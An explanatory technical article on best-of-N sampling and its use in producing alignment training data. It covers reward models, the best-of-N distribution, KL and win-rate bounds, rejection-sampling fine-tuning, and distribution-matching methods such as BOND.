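# Best-of-N Sampling and Repeated Random Sampling for Alignment Training Data

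## Sampling, scoring and the kinds of training data

Best-of-N sampling improves a language model's answers by having the model produce N responses to the same request, scoring them with a second program, and keeping the highest-scoring one. Developers first used it to get better answers from a finished model without further training, and now also use it to make training data. The highest-scoring response can become an example for the model to imitate, or a high-scoring and a low-scoring response can be paired to show the model which one people would prefer. Much of the data for alignment training, the stage that shapes a model's conduct towards what developers and users want, comes from this sampling and scoring.

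Best-of-N sampling is attractive partly because it saves human labour. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) notes that people find it much easier to pick the best of several responses than to write a good one. Once developers have enough of these picks to train a scoring model, that model can do the picking, and the supply of new examples then depends mostly on computing time.

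### How one prompt yields many responses

A prompt is the text a language model receives, such as a question, an instruction, or the whole conversation so far. The response is the text the model returns, which the introductory textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls a completion. The model builds the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, converts the numbers into probabilities, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In this sense, a language model is a probability distribution over responses. In reinforcement learning (training by reward), such a distribution is called a "policy", and "the policy" always means the model being trained. The reference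 policy is a fixed model, often a copy of the policy from before training, that developers use to draw responses or measure change.

A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The software divides each token's number z by the temperature T before the conversion:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at temperature T = 1. At T = 0.5 these become about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. As T approaches 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so it returns the same response on every run. At higher temperatures, one different word in the opening sentence can lead to a different answer, because every token depends on the ones before it.

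Best-of-N needs varied responses, since eight copies of one response leave nothing to choose between. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. For their final human evaluations, they took one summary per post at temperature 0, which had given better results than higher temperatures. When they wanted several candidates to choose among, they sampled at temperature 0.7.

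Repeated random sampling means running the same model on the same prompt several times, with each draw independent of the others. If a model solves a problem on 5 per cent of draws, the chance that eight draws contain at least one solution is therefore 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. They use "coverage" for how much probability the sampling model gives to good responses.

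### Reward models and verifiers

For open-ended requests the usual scorer is a reward model, a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. It learns from comparisons. In the summarisation work, labellers saw two summaries of one post and picked the better, and training then reduced this loss (the quantity that training tries to make small):

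reward-model loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other))

Here r is the score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, and it falls as the preferred summary's score rises above the other's. In *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a question-answering model with access to a web browser, a gap of one point corresponds to a 73 per cent chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring answer. Because only gaps enter the loss, the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. A negative score therefore means the summary is worse than the average human one, though it may still be quite good.

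The judgments behind these scores are noisy. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63 per cent of the time. OpenAI's summarisation team trained and monitored its labellers closely, and they agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. A reward model can at best imitate such labels well. OpenAI's post on the summarisation project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, calls the reward model only a proxy for human preferences and reports that optimising against it eventually made the summaries worse. This is called reward over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

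When a task has a checkable answer, developers can instead use a verifier, a program that marks a response right or wrong, for example by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer. The reward is then 1 or 0. Older work used the word differently. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), the verifier is a trained model that estimates whether a solution is correct, and the mechanical check of the final answer only supplies its training labels. A trained verifier can make the same mistakes as a reward model, while a mechanical check has the narrower weakness of passing solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

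### Drawing and choosing

Best-of-N uses repeated random sampling to draw responses, then chooses among them. The phrase "best-of-N versus repeated random sampling" could therefore refer to any of three comparisons.

One comparison tests whether selection improves training by training one copy of the model on the highest-scoring response to each prompt and another on a response chosen at random from the same draws. Lambert includes this control in the textbook's exercises, pairing every run that selects by reward with one that selects at random. If the two copies perform equally well, either the scores carry no useful information or the draws were too similar for selection to matter.

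Methods also differ in how many of the sampled responses they use. A developer who samples eight responses can keep one, pair a good one with a bad one, or train on all eight with different weights. The responses also need not be sampled independently. The model can revise an earlier attempt, or a search program can steer a response while it is being generated. If an experiment changes two of these things at once, for example by comparing the best of eight independent responses with a pair taken from a chain of revisions, researchers cannot tell which change mattered.

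### Eight responses to one prompt

Suppose a user asks how to tell an employer about a costly mistake, and the policy produces eight responses. A reward model scores them, in the order they were drawn, as 1.2, −0.4, 0.3, 2.1, 0.8, −1.5, 0.1 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean, is about 1.0. Response 4, which scored highest, might offer a plan and a draft message, while response 6, which scored lowest, might advise saying nothing. These eight scored responses can be used to make five kinds of training data.

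| Use of the draws | What goes into the training data | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Random response | One response picked by lot, say response 7 (0.1) | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Best response | Response 4 (2.1) | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Random pair | Two picked by lot, say response 5 (0.8) as chosen and response 3 (0.3) as rejected | DPO |
| Best-worst pair | Response 4 (2.1) as chosen, response 6 (−1.5) as rejected | DPO |
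| All eight | Every response, with weights 0.8, −0.8, −0.1, 1.7, 0.4, −1.9, −0.3 and 0.2 | GRPO |

A response picked at random has an average reward of 0.4, so keeping the best one raises the reward of the training example by 1.7 on average. For pairs, the difference in reward between the two responses matters more than how high their rewards are. The eight responses form 28 pairs with an average gap of about 1.3, while the gap between the best and the worst is 3.6. On the *WebGPT* scale, a gap of 3.6 means that labellers would prefer the higher-scoring response about 97 per cent of the time. For the random pair in the table, which has a gap of 0.5, the figure is 62 per cent, so the reward model's own scores imply that human labellers would disagree with more than a third of the labels on such pairs.

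Of the five uses, a random response needs one draw, a random pair needs two, and the other three need all eight. This difference matters when sampling takes up a large share of the compute.

### From data to updates

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the responses in a dataset more probable. Write x for the prompt, y for the response and π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives to that response:

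SFT loss = −log π(y | x)

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the loss is a sum over tokens. A token to which the policy already gives 90 per cent probability adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a token at 1 per cent adds 4.6, so the tokens that the policy was unlikely to produce have the most influence on training. The loss does not include the reward. Once response 4 is in the dataset, it counts the same however narrowly it won, and the seven losing responses are not used in training.

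Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is SFT on the sampled responses that scored highest or passed a verifier. Lambert describes it as among the most widely used methods of preference fine-tuning and among the least documented. The name comes from statistics, where rejection sampling imitates a distribution that is hard to draw from directly by drawing from an easier one and discarding the draws that fail a test. The term is used inconsistently. For example, *WebGPT* uses "rejection sampling" to mean picking an answer with no training afterwards, which Lambert calls best-of-N.

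When there is more than one prompt, the highest-scoring responses can be selected for each prompt or across all prompts. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Keeping the top response per prompt gives five examples. Keeping the top five of all twenty responses gives the same number, but two of them answer the third prompt and none answers the fifth, whose best response scored only 0.6. Selecting across all prompts therefore favours prompts on which the model already scores well.

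Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preference pairs, each made of one prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. It compares the policy with the reference policy. Let c be the logarithm of how many times more probable the chosen response is under the policy than under the reference, and let d be the same quantity for the rejected response:

c = log( π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x) )

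d = log( π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x) )

DPO loss = −log σ( β (c − d) )

This loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, with the change in log-probability replacing the score, and it lets developers train the policy on pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning loop. The constant β sets how strongly a given change affects the loss. When training starts from the reference policy, c and d are both 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the policy then doubles the probability of response 4 and halves that of response 6, the loss at β = 0.1 falls to about 0.63. The loss depends on c and d only through their difference. Here too, the size of the reward gap has no effect, so the best-worst pair and the random pair each count simply as one chosen and one rejected response.

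Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the sizes. It is a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives each one an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse it did than the rest of the group:

advantage of response i = (reward of response i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

For response 4, the weight is (2.1 − 0.4) / 1.0, or about 1.7, and the same calculation gives the other weights in the table. As Lambert explains for this family of algorithms, each update multiplies the direction that would make a response more probable by a number for how good the response was, so a positive number raises the probability and a negative one lowers it. Response 3 has a positive reward, 0.3, but is still pushed down slightly because the group's average reward was higher. Of all the responses, response 6 gets the strongest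 push, which is also downwards.

Algorithms in this family train the policy on on-policy data, which are responses from the model being trained or a recent copy of it. SFT and DPO can use on-policy data too, but they can also train on a stored dataset from an older or different model.

Reinforcement learning usually restrains how far the policy drifts from the reference. The standard measure of this drift is the KL divergence, the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over responses drawn from the policy. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference rarely produces. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of this log-ratio from the reward to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of summary and to keep its summaries close to those the reward model was trained on.

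### From reranking to training data

Best-of-N was a sideline in that project. The main method was reinforcement learning, which took about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7-billion-parameter model (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). As a simple alternative, the team sampled N summaries from a model with only supervised training, scored them with a reward model and kept the top one, with N ranging from 8 to 512. They also compared scoring rules with N up to 2,048. Selecting by ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, stopped improving the summaries at a smaller N and a lower quality than selecting by reward model. The team also used best-of-N summaries to produce training data, though at this early stage only for the reward model and not for the policy. The first reward model picked the best of eight summaries, labellers compared those picks with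 other summaries, and the team used the results to help train the second reward model. By the counts in the paper's appendix, a little under a fifth of the comparisons used to train the final reward models involved at least one best-of-N summary.

Over the next two years other teams scaled up both uses. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* describes sampling 100 solutions to each test problem and returning the one with the highest score. For *WebGPT*, evaluators preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68 per cent of the time. The figure was 58 per cent for a model trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, but that model had to generate only one answer per question. Anthropic then gave its crowdworkers a best-of-N system, mostly with 16 samples, and collected 52,000 helpfulness comparisons from it, compared with 44,000 from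 the plain model. Fine-tuning the policy on the highest-scoring samples spread in 2023. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) credits it to several groups working that year, including Dong and colleagues and the developers of Meta's Llama 2. Dong and colleagues' method, RAFT, repeats the cycle of sampling, selecting and fine-tuning. The Llama 2 developers sampled responses only from their largest chat model and fine-tuned the smaller ones on the best of them.

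## What keeping the best of N does to the distribution of responses

Best-of-N sampling does not change the reference policy's parameters, but the selected responses follow a different distribution from the reference policy's. Someone who sees only the best of 16 responses is in effect using a new policy. Its probabilities depend only on the reference policy and the ranking, and from them one can calculate how much better the responses become and how far they move from the reference.

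### From ranks to probabilities

We can lay out all the possible responses to a prompt along a line of length 1, from lowest reward to highest, with each response covering a stretch as long as its probability. Drawing one response is then the same as picking a random point on the line and taking the response that covers it. Best-of-N picks N points and keeps the response at the rightmost one. A single point falls to the left of position t with probability t, so all N points do so with probability t^N.

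Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the best-of-N distribution this way. Let F be the share of draws that score no higher than a given response, and F⁻ the share that score strictly lower. The response covers the stretch from F⁻ to F, and best-of-N returns it when the rightmost point lands there:

probability under best-of-N = F^N − (F⁻)^N

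One of their examples has three possible responses, with probabilities of 30, 60 and 10 per cent from worst to best. The best of four draws is the worst response 0.8 per cent of the time (0.3⁴), the middle one 64.8 per cent (0.9⁴ − 0.3⁴) and the best one 34.4 per cent (1 − 0.9⁴). Selection more than triples the share of the best response and almost eliminates the worst.

Most open-ended prompts allow so many responses that each has a tiny probability. F and F⁻ are then almost equal, and selection multiplies the probability of a response by a simple factor:

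multiplier = N × F^(N−1)

With N = 16, a response at the top of the ranking becomes 16 times more probable, while one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less probable. Only responses in the top 17 per cent of the distribution become more probable. Selection multiplies a response's probability by at most N, so a response that the reference policy produces once in a million draws has a probability of at most 16 in a million.

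Only the rank of a response enters these formulas. If a reward model doubled all its scores, best-of-N would return exactly the same responses.

A verifier gives only two scores, so many responses tie, and the formula applies to each tied group as a whole. If a quarter of draws pass, the best of 16 passes about 99 per cent of the time. Among passing responses, the relative probabilities stay the same as under the reference policy, however large N is.

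### Win rate and KL divergence

The win rate of a policy is the chance that one of its responses scores higher than a single draw from the reference policy, with a tie counting as half a win. For best-of-N, Beirami and colleagues suggest imagining N + 1 draws from the reference policy, with N of them assigned to best-of-N and the last one to its opponent. Each draw is equally likely to be the highest of all, and the opponent wins only if that draw is its own:

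win rate = 1 − 1/(N + 1) = N/(N + 1)

Ties lower the win rate, because each counts as half a win and best-of-N would have won most of them if all scores had been distinct. N/(N + 1) is therefore an upper bound. In the example with three responses, the best of four has a win rate of about 72 per cent, while the formula gives 80 per cent.

The KL divergence from the reference is the average logarithm of the multiplier, taken over the responses that best-of-N returns. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* begins with a rough guess. If best-of-N always returned something from the top 1/N of the distribution, it would multiply the probability of every response there by N, and the KL divergence would be log N. In fact the best of 16 falls outside the top sixteenth about 36 per cent of the time, so the true figure is a little lower. The logarithm of the multiplier is log N + (N − 1) log F, and log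 F averages −1/N over the best of N draws, which gives

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural.

Many papers, including that of Stiennon and colleagues, used this formula as if it were exact. Beirami and colleagues gave a counterexample in which the model has two equally likely responses and one is better. Selection can at most return the better response every time, which doubles its probability, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at N = 64 and keeps growing as N increases.

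The formula is inaccurate when the same response appears more than once among the N draws, because a repeat adds no new response to choose from. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. For 16 draws and a δ of one in a million, that bound is about 0.0005 nats, which is negligible. The error grows without limit once N is large compared with 1/ε, where ε is the reference probability of the best response. For short factual answers, this happens at small N. When Beirami and colleagues asked Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for the capital of France, the formula was already quite inaccurate at around 20 draws. They propose an estimator that uses the reference probability of the selected response, and it stayed close to the true value in their numerical tests.

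*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the same bound differently. It starts with N independent random numbers from an exponential distribution, where the KL divergence between the largest and a single one is exactly log N − (N − 1)/N. Mapping these numbers to responses can merge different numbers into the same response, but it cannot increase the KL divergence, so the formula is an upper bound for best-of-N. The bound is an equality when the reward varies continuously and no two responses share a score. Because the formula never understates the drift, published plots that use it to set reward against KL divergence make best-of-N look slightly worse than it is.

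### Diminishing returns

The table applies these formulas to a case without ties. The reward column also assumes that rewards are normally distributed. John D. Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the integral for their expected maximum.

| N | Win rate against one draw | KL divergence (nats) | Expected best reward (standard deviations above the mean) | Reward gained per extra draw since the row above |
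|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.062 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 2.34 | 0.012 |
| 256 | 99.6% | 4.55 | 2.83 | 0.0025 |

Each row uses four times as many draws as the one before. The first three extra draws raise the expected reward by a full standard deviation, while the 192 extra draws between N = 64 and N = 256 raise it by about half of one. The win rate, which cannot exceed 100%, levels off even more sharply, rising by 30 points between the first two rows and by about one point between the last two.

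If rewards are normally distributed, the expected maximum grows roughly as the square root of 2 log N, so each further standard deviation takes many times more draws than the last. The approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* puts the expected maximum at 3 standard deviations above the mean for about 450 draws and at 4 for about 18,000. Real rewards may not be normal. The gains from increasing N run out sooner if rewards have a ceiling and last longer if a few responses are far better than the rest.

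The KL divergence also grows slowly, by about 1.4 nats for each fourfold increase in N. OpenAI describes this slow growth as the main limitation of best-of-N. In its summarisation work, reinforcement learning could typically move the policy about 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and best-of-N would need around 60,000 draws per prompt to move it as far.

### The optimum of reinforcement learning

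Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference

where β sets the price of drift. For any policy, this quantity equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between that policy and one particular distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r / β) / Z

Here r is the reward of response y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The divergence from π* is smallest when the policy equals π*, so π* is the optimum. π* is the reference distribution tilted exponentially by reward. DPO has the same target when its model of preferences is correct. Nobody can calculate Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response, and training only approximates π*. Best-of-N only requires drawing responses and scoring them.

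The tilt depends on the size of the rewards, while best-of-N depends only on their order. Among the eight scored responses to the question about a costly mistake, the top two had rewards of 2.1 and 1.2. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the odds of the first against the second by 2.5. If the scores were doubled, the factor would be 6. With normal rewards and a fixed β, the tilt also produces four times the KL divergence on a prompt whose rewards are twice as spread out, whereas best-of-N produces about the same divergence on every prompt with few ties.

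When rewards are normally distributed, the tilt shifts the whole reward distribution upwards without changing its spread. At a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, the same as for best-of-16, the tilted policy raises the average reward by 1.92 standard deviations, while best-of-16 raises it by 1.77. Mroueh proves that no policy can exceed 1.92 at this divergence, either for normal rewards or for any reward whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with the same variance. Yet the tilted policy wins only 91.2 per cent of comparisons with a single draw, and best-of-16 wins 94.1 per cent. The rewards of best-of-16 are only about half as spread out, so it seldom returns a response poor enough to lose. The tilted policy loses more often, but its best responses earn higher rewards.

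The best-of-N and tilted distributions coincide only in a special case. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) derive this case for rewards without ties. Best-of-N weights a response by F^(N−1) and the tilt weights it by exp(r / β), so they agree only if log F is a linear function of the reward. The rewards must then have a maximum, with their density falling exponentially below it, and nothing forces a real reward model's scores to follow that distribution.

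Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that best-of-N and the tilt become equivalent as responses lengthen, if the model draws each token independently and the reward is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this to text in which each token depends on a limited stretch of the preceding text, and show that the KL divergence between the two policies, divided by response length, shrinks to zero. Both results need N to grow exponentially with length. At a drift of 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token response would take e²⁰ draws, or about 485 million. Agreement can appear much earlier in small cases. In a toy model of Yang and colleagues with three possible tokens and ten-token responses, the average outcome of best-of-3 was already very close to the optimum. But for N between 4 and 256 and responses of ordinary length, the limit theorems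 guarantee little.

A looser approximation in *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) does apply at finite N. Under assumptions it describes as strong, the paper treats best-of-N as an exponential tilt whose strength grows roughly as the square root of log N. This fits the table, where large increases in N shift responses only modestly further towards high rewards.

### Why best-of-N is nearly optimal for win rate

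The normal example suggests that best-of-N does better on win rate than on average reward. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, ask which policy has the highest win rate at a given KL divergence, and how far best-of-N falls short of it.

Without ties, a response that scores higher than a share F of the reference draws beats a random one with probability F. The win rate of a policy is therefore the average F of its responses. Maximising it under a KL limit is the reinforcement-learning problem again with F in place of the reward, so the optimal policy tilts exponentially by rank:

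π_optimal(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(cF) / Z

The constant c sets the amount of drift. Gui and colleagues compare this policy with best-of-N at the same KL divergence. The difference in win rate is largest at N = 2, where it is just under one percentage point, and it shrinks as N grows. Their formulas give win rates of 67.6 per cent for the optimal policy and 66.7 per cent for best-of-N at N = 2, and 80.4 and 80.0 per cent at N = 4. At N = 16 the two differ by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

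At N = 4, the two policies change response probabilities by similar amounts. Best-of-4 multiplies the probability of a median-ranked response by 0.50, and the optimal policy multiplies it by 0.42. For the top-ranked responses, the multipliers are 4 and about 5. The optimal policy keeps about 4 per cent of the very worst responses' original probability, while best-of-4 keeps almost none.

Gui and colleagues also describe best-of-N as reinforcement learning with the reward transformed to log F and β = 1/(N − 1), since exp((N − 1) log F) is F^(N−1). Log F is close to 0 for good responses and falls towards minus infinity for the worst, so best-of-N behaves like a policy trained with heavy penalties for poor responses and small bonuses for excellent ones.

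A close relative of best-of-N, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, keeps drawing until one response clears a fixed reward threshold. At a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, it wins 92.0 per cent of comparisons, two points fewer than best-of-16, but it needs only about six draws on average. With a threshold that takes 16 draws on average, it wins 96.9 per cent, at a KL divergence of 2.77 nats. Best-of-N is nearly optimal for a given KL divergence, but a developer who cares more about computing time can do better with rewind-and-repeat.

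If the assumptions hold, no training method can beat best-of-N by as much as a percentage point in win rate without moving further from the reference. Best-of-N is therefore a sensible target for a trained policy to imitate, and doing so would avoid drawing N responses for every user request.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem's most important assumption is that the ranking is correct. The same reward selects the responses and decides which one wins, so N/(N + 1) is the win rate as measured by that reward. Human evaluators gave *WebGPT*'s best-of-64 answers a win rate of only 68 per cent, compared with 98.5 per cent in the table. Some of the gap comes from noise in the evaluators' judgments, which would make even a perfect ranking lose some comparisons, and some comes from the reward model's errors. Gui and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by relabelling human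 preference data with an existing reward model and treating its scores as the truth.

A weaker form of the result holds when the ranking is imperfect. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure a reward model's error by how often it ranks two responses drawn from the reference model in the wrong order. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is still optimal for win rate if such errors are rare, though too large an N favours responses that the reward model has overrated. Huang and colleagues had earlier found best-of-N suboptimal, but they judged policies by expected true reward and reward models by squared error.

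Win rate is a natural goal when the only evidence is people's preferences between pairs of responses, because such evidence establishes the order of responses much more reliably than the size of the differences between them. Win rate counts a narrow win the same as an overwhelming one. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it unsuitable where rewards have an absolute scale. For instance, if a bad response could injure someone, how bad it is matters more than how many others it beats.

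The assumption that no two responses tie is reasonable for long answers but not for short ones, as the KL formula showed. Using KL divergence as a measure of unwanted change is more doubtful. Gui and colleagues' KL estimates did not reflect large differences in response length between trained models, though a reader would notice at once that answers had nearly doubled in length.

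## Fine-tuning on the best response

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) moves the extra computation of best-of-N from users' requests to training. If the policy learned perfectly from the best of N responses to each training prompt, a single response from it would then follow the best-of-N distribution.

### One round

A round starts with a set of prompts and a finished reward model or verifier. Lambert notes that developers can reuse every prompt from the earlier supervised stage, at some risk of overfitting. For sampling, shubhamg's *Notes on RLHF* summarises the textbook's settings as 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt at temperatures of 0.7 to 1.0. The reward model then ranks the responses, and the developer fine-tunes on the top ones with the ordinary SFT loss. In an example from *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, the developer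 generates ten responses to each of 100,000 prompts, a million in total, to get 100,000 training examples. A second round repeats these steps with new responses from the fine-tuned model.

A verifier often passes several responses to the same prompt, and keeping all of them skews the data toward easy prompts. With eight draws, a prompt that the model solves 80 per cent of the time supplies 6.4 examples on average, 16 times as many as the 0.4 from a prompt that it solves 5 per cent of the time. Dai and Du (2026) point out in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that pooling the passing responses weights each prompt by its pass rate and leaves out the prompts that the model never solves.

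Capping the number of passing responses kept per prompt reduces the skew. For the weather-reporting agent in *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), the developers kept at most two successful attempts per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. But a cap doesn't help when a prompt has no passing responses. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model reordered lists of recommended items, and a response passed only if it put the known correct item first. Eight draws on each of 6,000 prompts produced a passing response for only 1,940, so the other two thirds, presumably the harder prompts, contributed nothing to training.

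### What unselected draws teach

Suppose the developer skipped the scoring and fine-tuned on one random draw per prompt. Write KL(p ‖ q) for the average of log(p/q) over responses drawn from p. The average SFT loss over draws from the reference policy is then

average loss = entropy of π_ref + KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The entropy measures how varied the reference policy's responses are, and training cannot change it. The loss is therefore lowest when π equals π_ref, which is where training starts. Each example changes the policy, but the changes cancel on average. Replacing π_ref in the formula with the best-of-N distribution moves the minimum to that distribution, so all of the expected improvement comes from selection.

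This holds for draws at temperature 1. Draws at temperature 0.7 come from a narrower distribution, so training on them narrows the policy even without selection. A control run without selection therefore needs draws at the same temperature as the best-of-N run.

Random sampling errors also add up over many rounds. If a kind of answer makes up 1 per cent of a model's output, a set of 100 draws has a 37 per cent chance of containing none, and training on such a set makes that kind of answer rarer still. *No Model Required* (2026) cites Shumailov and colleagues' finding that repeatedly training a model on its own output eventually produces text with little variety unless developers keep adding real data. It also cites evidence that keeping only the highest-scoring samples can slow the decline.

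### Why repetition pays

The second round of RFT draws from a better model than the first. A response that outranks a share F of the reference policy's draws outranks a share F^N of best-of-N responses. If the developer now draws M responses from the best-of-N policy, the chance that they all score below that response is

(F^N)^M = F^(MN)

This is the same as for best-of-MN from the original model. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this rule. Three rounds with N = 4 take 12 draws per prompt and, if the policy learns each round perfectly, reach best-of-64 (4 × 4 × 4), while 12 draws from the original model give only best-of-12. Six rounds with N = 2 also reach best-of-64 with 12 draws, but require twice as many training runs.

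Repeated rounds save more draws the further the policy moves. Eight perfectly learned rounds with N = 4 take 32 draws per prompt and move the policy slightly more than 10 nats. A single round would need around 60,000 draws to move it that far. Large N had taken too much compute for best-of-N to drift as far as the point where OpenAI's summaries began to get worse, and repetition removes this protection.

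With a pass-or-fail verifier, the argument stops applying sooner, because a policy that had perfectly learned the passing responses would pass every time on those prompts, and a second round would change nothing. Further rounds help only because learning is imperfect, or because training on solved prompts helps the model solve new ones.

### Why three rounds fall short of best-of-64

Perfect learning is the assumption least likely to hold here. If each round with N = 4 improves the model only as much as best-of-2 would, three rounds are equivalent to best-of-8, which is worse than taking the best of 12 samples from the original model.

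Experiments suggest that plain RFT learns poorly. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on the best of eight responses and saw only a marginal improvement over the reference model. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, found that the same kind of training could not combine high reward with a low KL divergence. A likely reason is that very little of the SFT loss reflects what made the response score highest, while most of it reflects ordinary variation in the model's wording. The KL divergence between best-of-8 and the reference is only 1.2 nats, whereas a 100-token response contributes about 100 nats to the loss if each token adds one nat.

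Selection needs draws that differ from one another, because four near-copies offer little more choice than one. Trained models lose variety even though best-of-64 multiplies no response's probability by more than 64, which should in theory prevent any single response from dominating if all of them start out rare. The GRAPE paper describes collapse onto patterns that the scorer favours as the most important problem with rejection sampling, and one that grows with the number of rounds. According to work cited in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026), the loss of variety arises during post-training, and changing the sampling settings alone cannot reverse it.

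Reward errors compound over repeated rounds in the same way as real improvements. Suppose 1 per cent of responses have a flaw that makes the reward model rank them above all others. If each round uses N = 4 and the model perfectly learns the distribution of selected responses, the flawed share rises to 4 per cent after one round, 47 per cent after three and 92 per cent after four.

### Matching the distribution directly

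In 2024, three research groups tried to get closer to best-of-N by using its formula in training, not just its samples. Their methods differ mainly in how they measure the mismatch between the policy and its target. The forward divergence, KL(best-of-N ‖ π), averages over the responses that best-of-N returns, so it is large when the policy no longer produces some of them. The reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ best-of-N), averages over the policy's responses, so it is large when the policy produces responses that best-of-N almost never returns.

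The prompt with three possible responses from the previous section shows the difference. Policies A and B are two imperfect imitations of best-of-4:

| | Worst response | Middle response | Best response | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.8% | 64.8% | 34.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | 20% | 52% | 28% | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Policy B | 1% | 95% | 4% | 0.49 | 0.28 |

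A is better by the forward measure, even though it gives the worst response one time in five, while B is better by the reverse measure, even though it almost never gives the best response. Dai and Du explain that SFT on selected responses minimises a forward divergence and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises a reverse one. A policy that matched its target exactly would bring both to zero, so the choice matters only because real policies don't match their targets exactly.

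**BOND.** Sessa and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, minimise a weighted sum of the two, called the Jeffreys divergence:

(1 − w) × KL(best-of-N ‖ π) + w × KL(π ‖ best-of-N)

The forward part is RFT. The reverse part is reinforcement learning with log F as the reward. The developer estimates F by drawing other responses from the reference policy and counting how many score no higher than the one being rewarded. On a summarisation task with N = 8, weighting the two parts equally reduced both divergences. It also raised the reward ranks of the policy's summaries about as much as the reverse part alone did, and more than the forward part alone did.

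Estimating F becomes risky at large N, because best-of-N weights responses by F^(N−1). Mistaking a rank of 0.90 for 0.95 inflates a response's weight by 6 per cent at N = 2 but 30-fold at N = 64. The practical version, J-BOND, therefore uses N = 2 and applies it repeatedly. It replaces separate rounds with a moving anchor, a running average of the policy's recent parameters, and at each step trains the policy towards the best of two draws from that anchor.

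J-BOND uses three responses per prompt, two from the anchor and one from the policy. The better anchor response serves as an SFT example. The policy's response gets a penalty of log 16 if it scores below both anchor responses, and no penalty otherwise. A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is log 2, which matches its log F reward of −log 2.

On Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND earned more reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, did at any of four penalty strengths. The same reward model was used for training and evaluation, so the higher reward could reflect either better responses or better exploitation of the reward model. Google later used J-BOND for its Gemma 1.1 models.

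**Variational best-of-N.** Amini and colleagues minimise the reverse divergence alone. Before training, they estimate F for each prompt from up to a few hundred reference responses. They then train with PPO, another standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. N appears only as a parameter in the objective, so targeting best-of-100 takes no more draws than targeting best-of-4.

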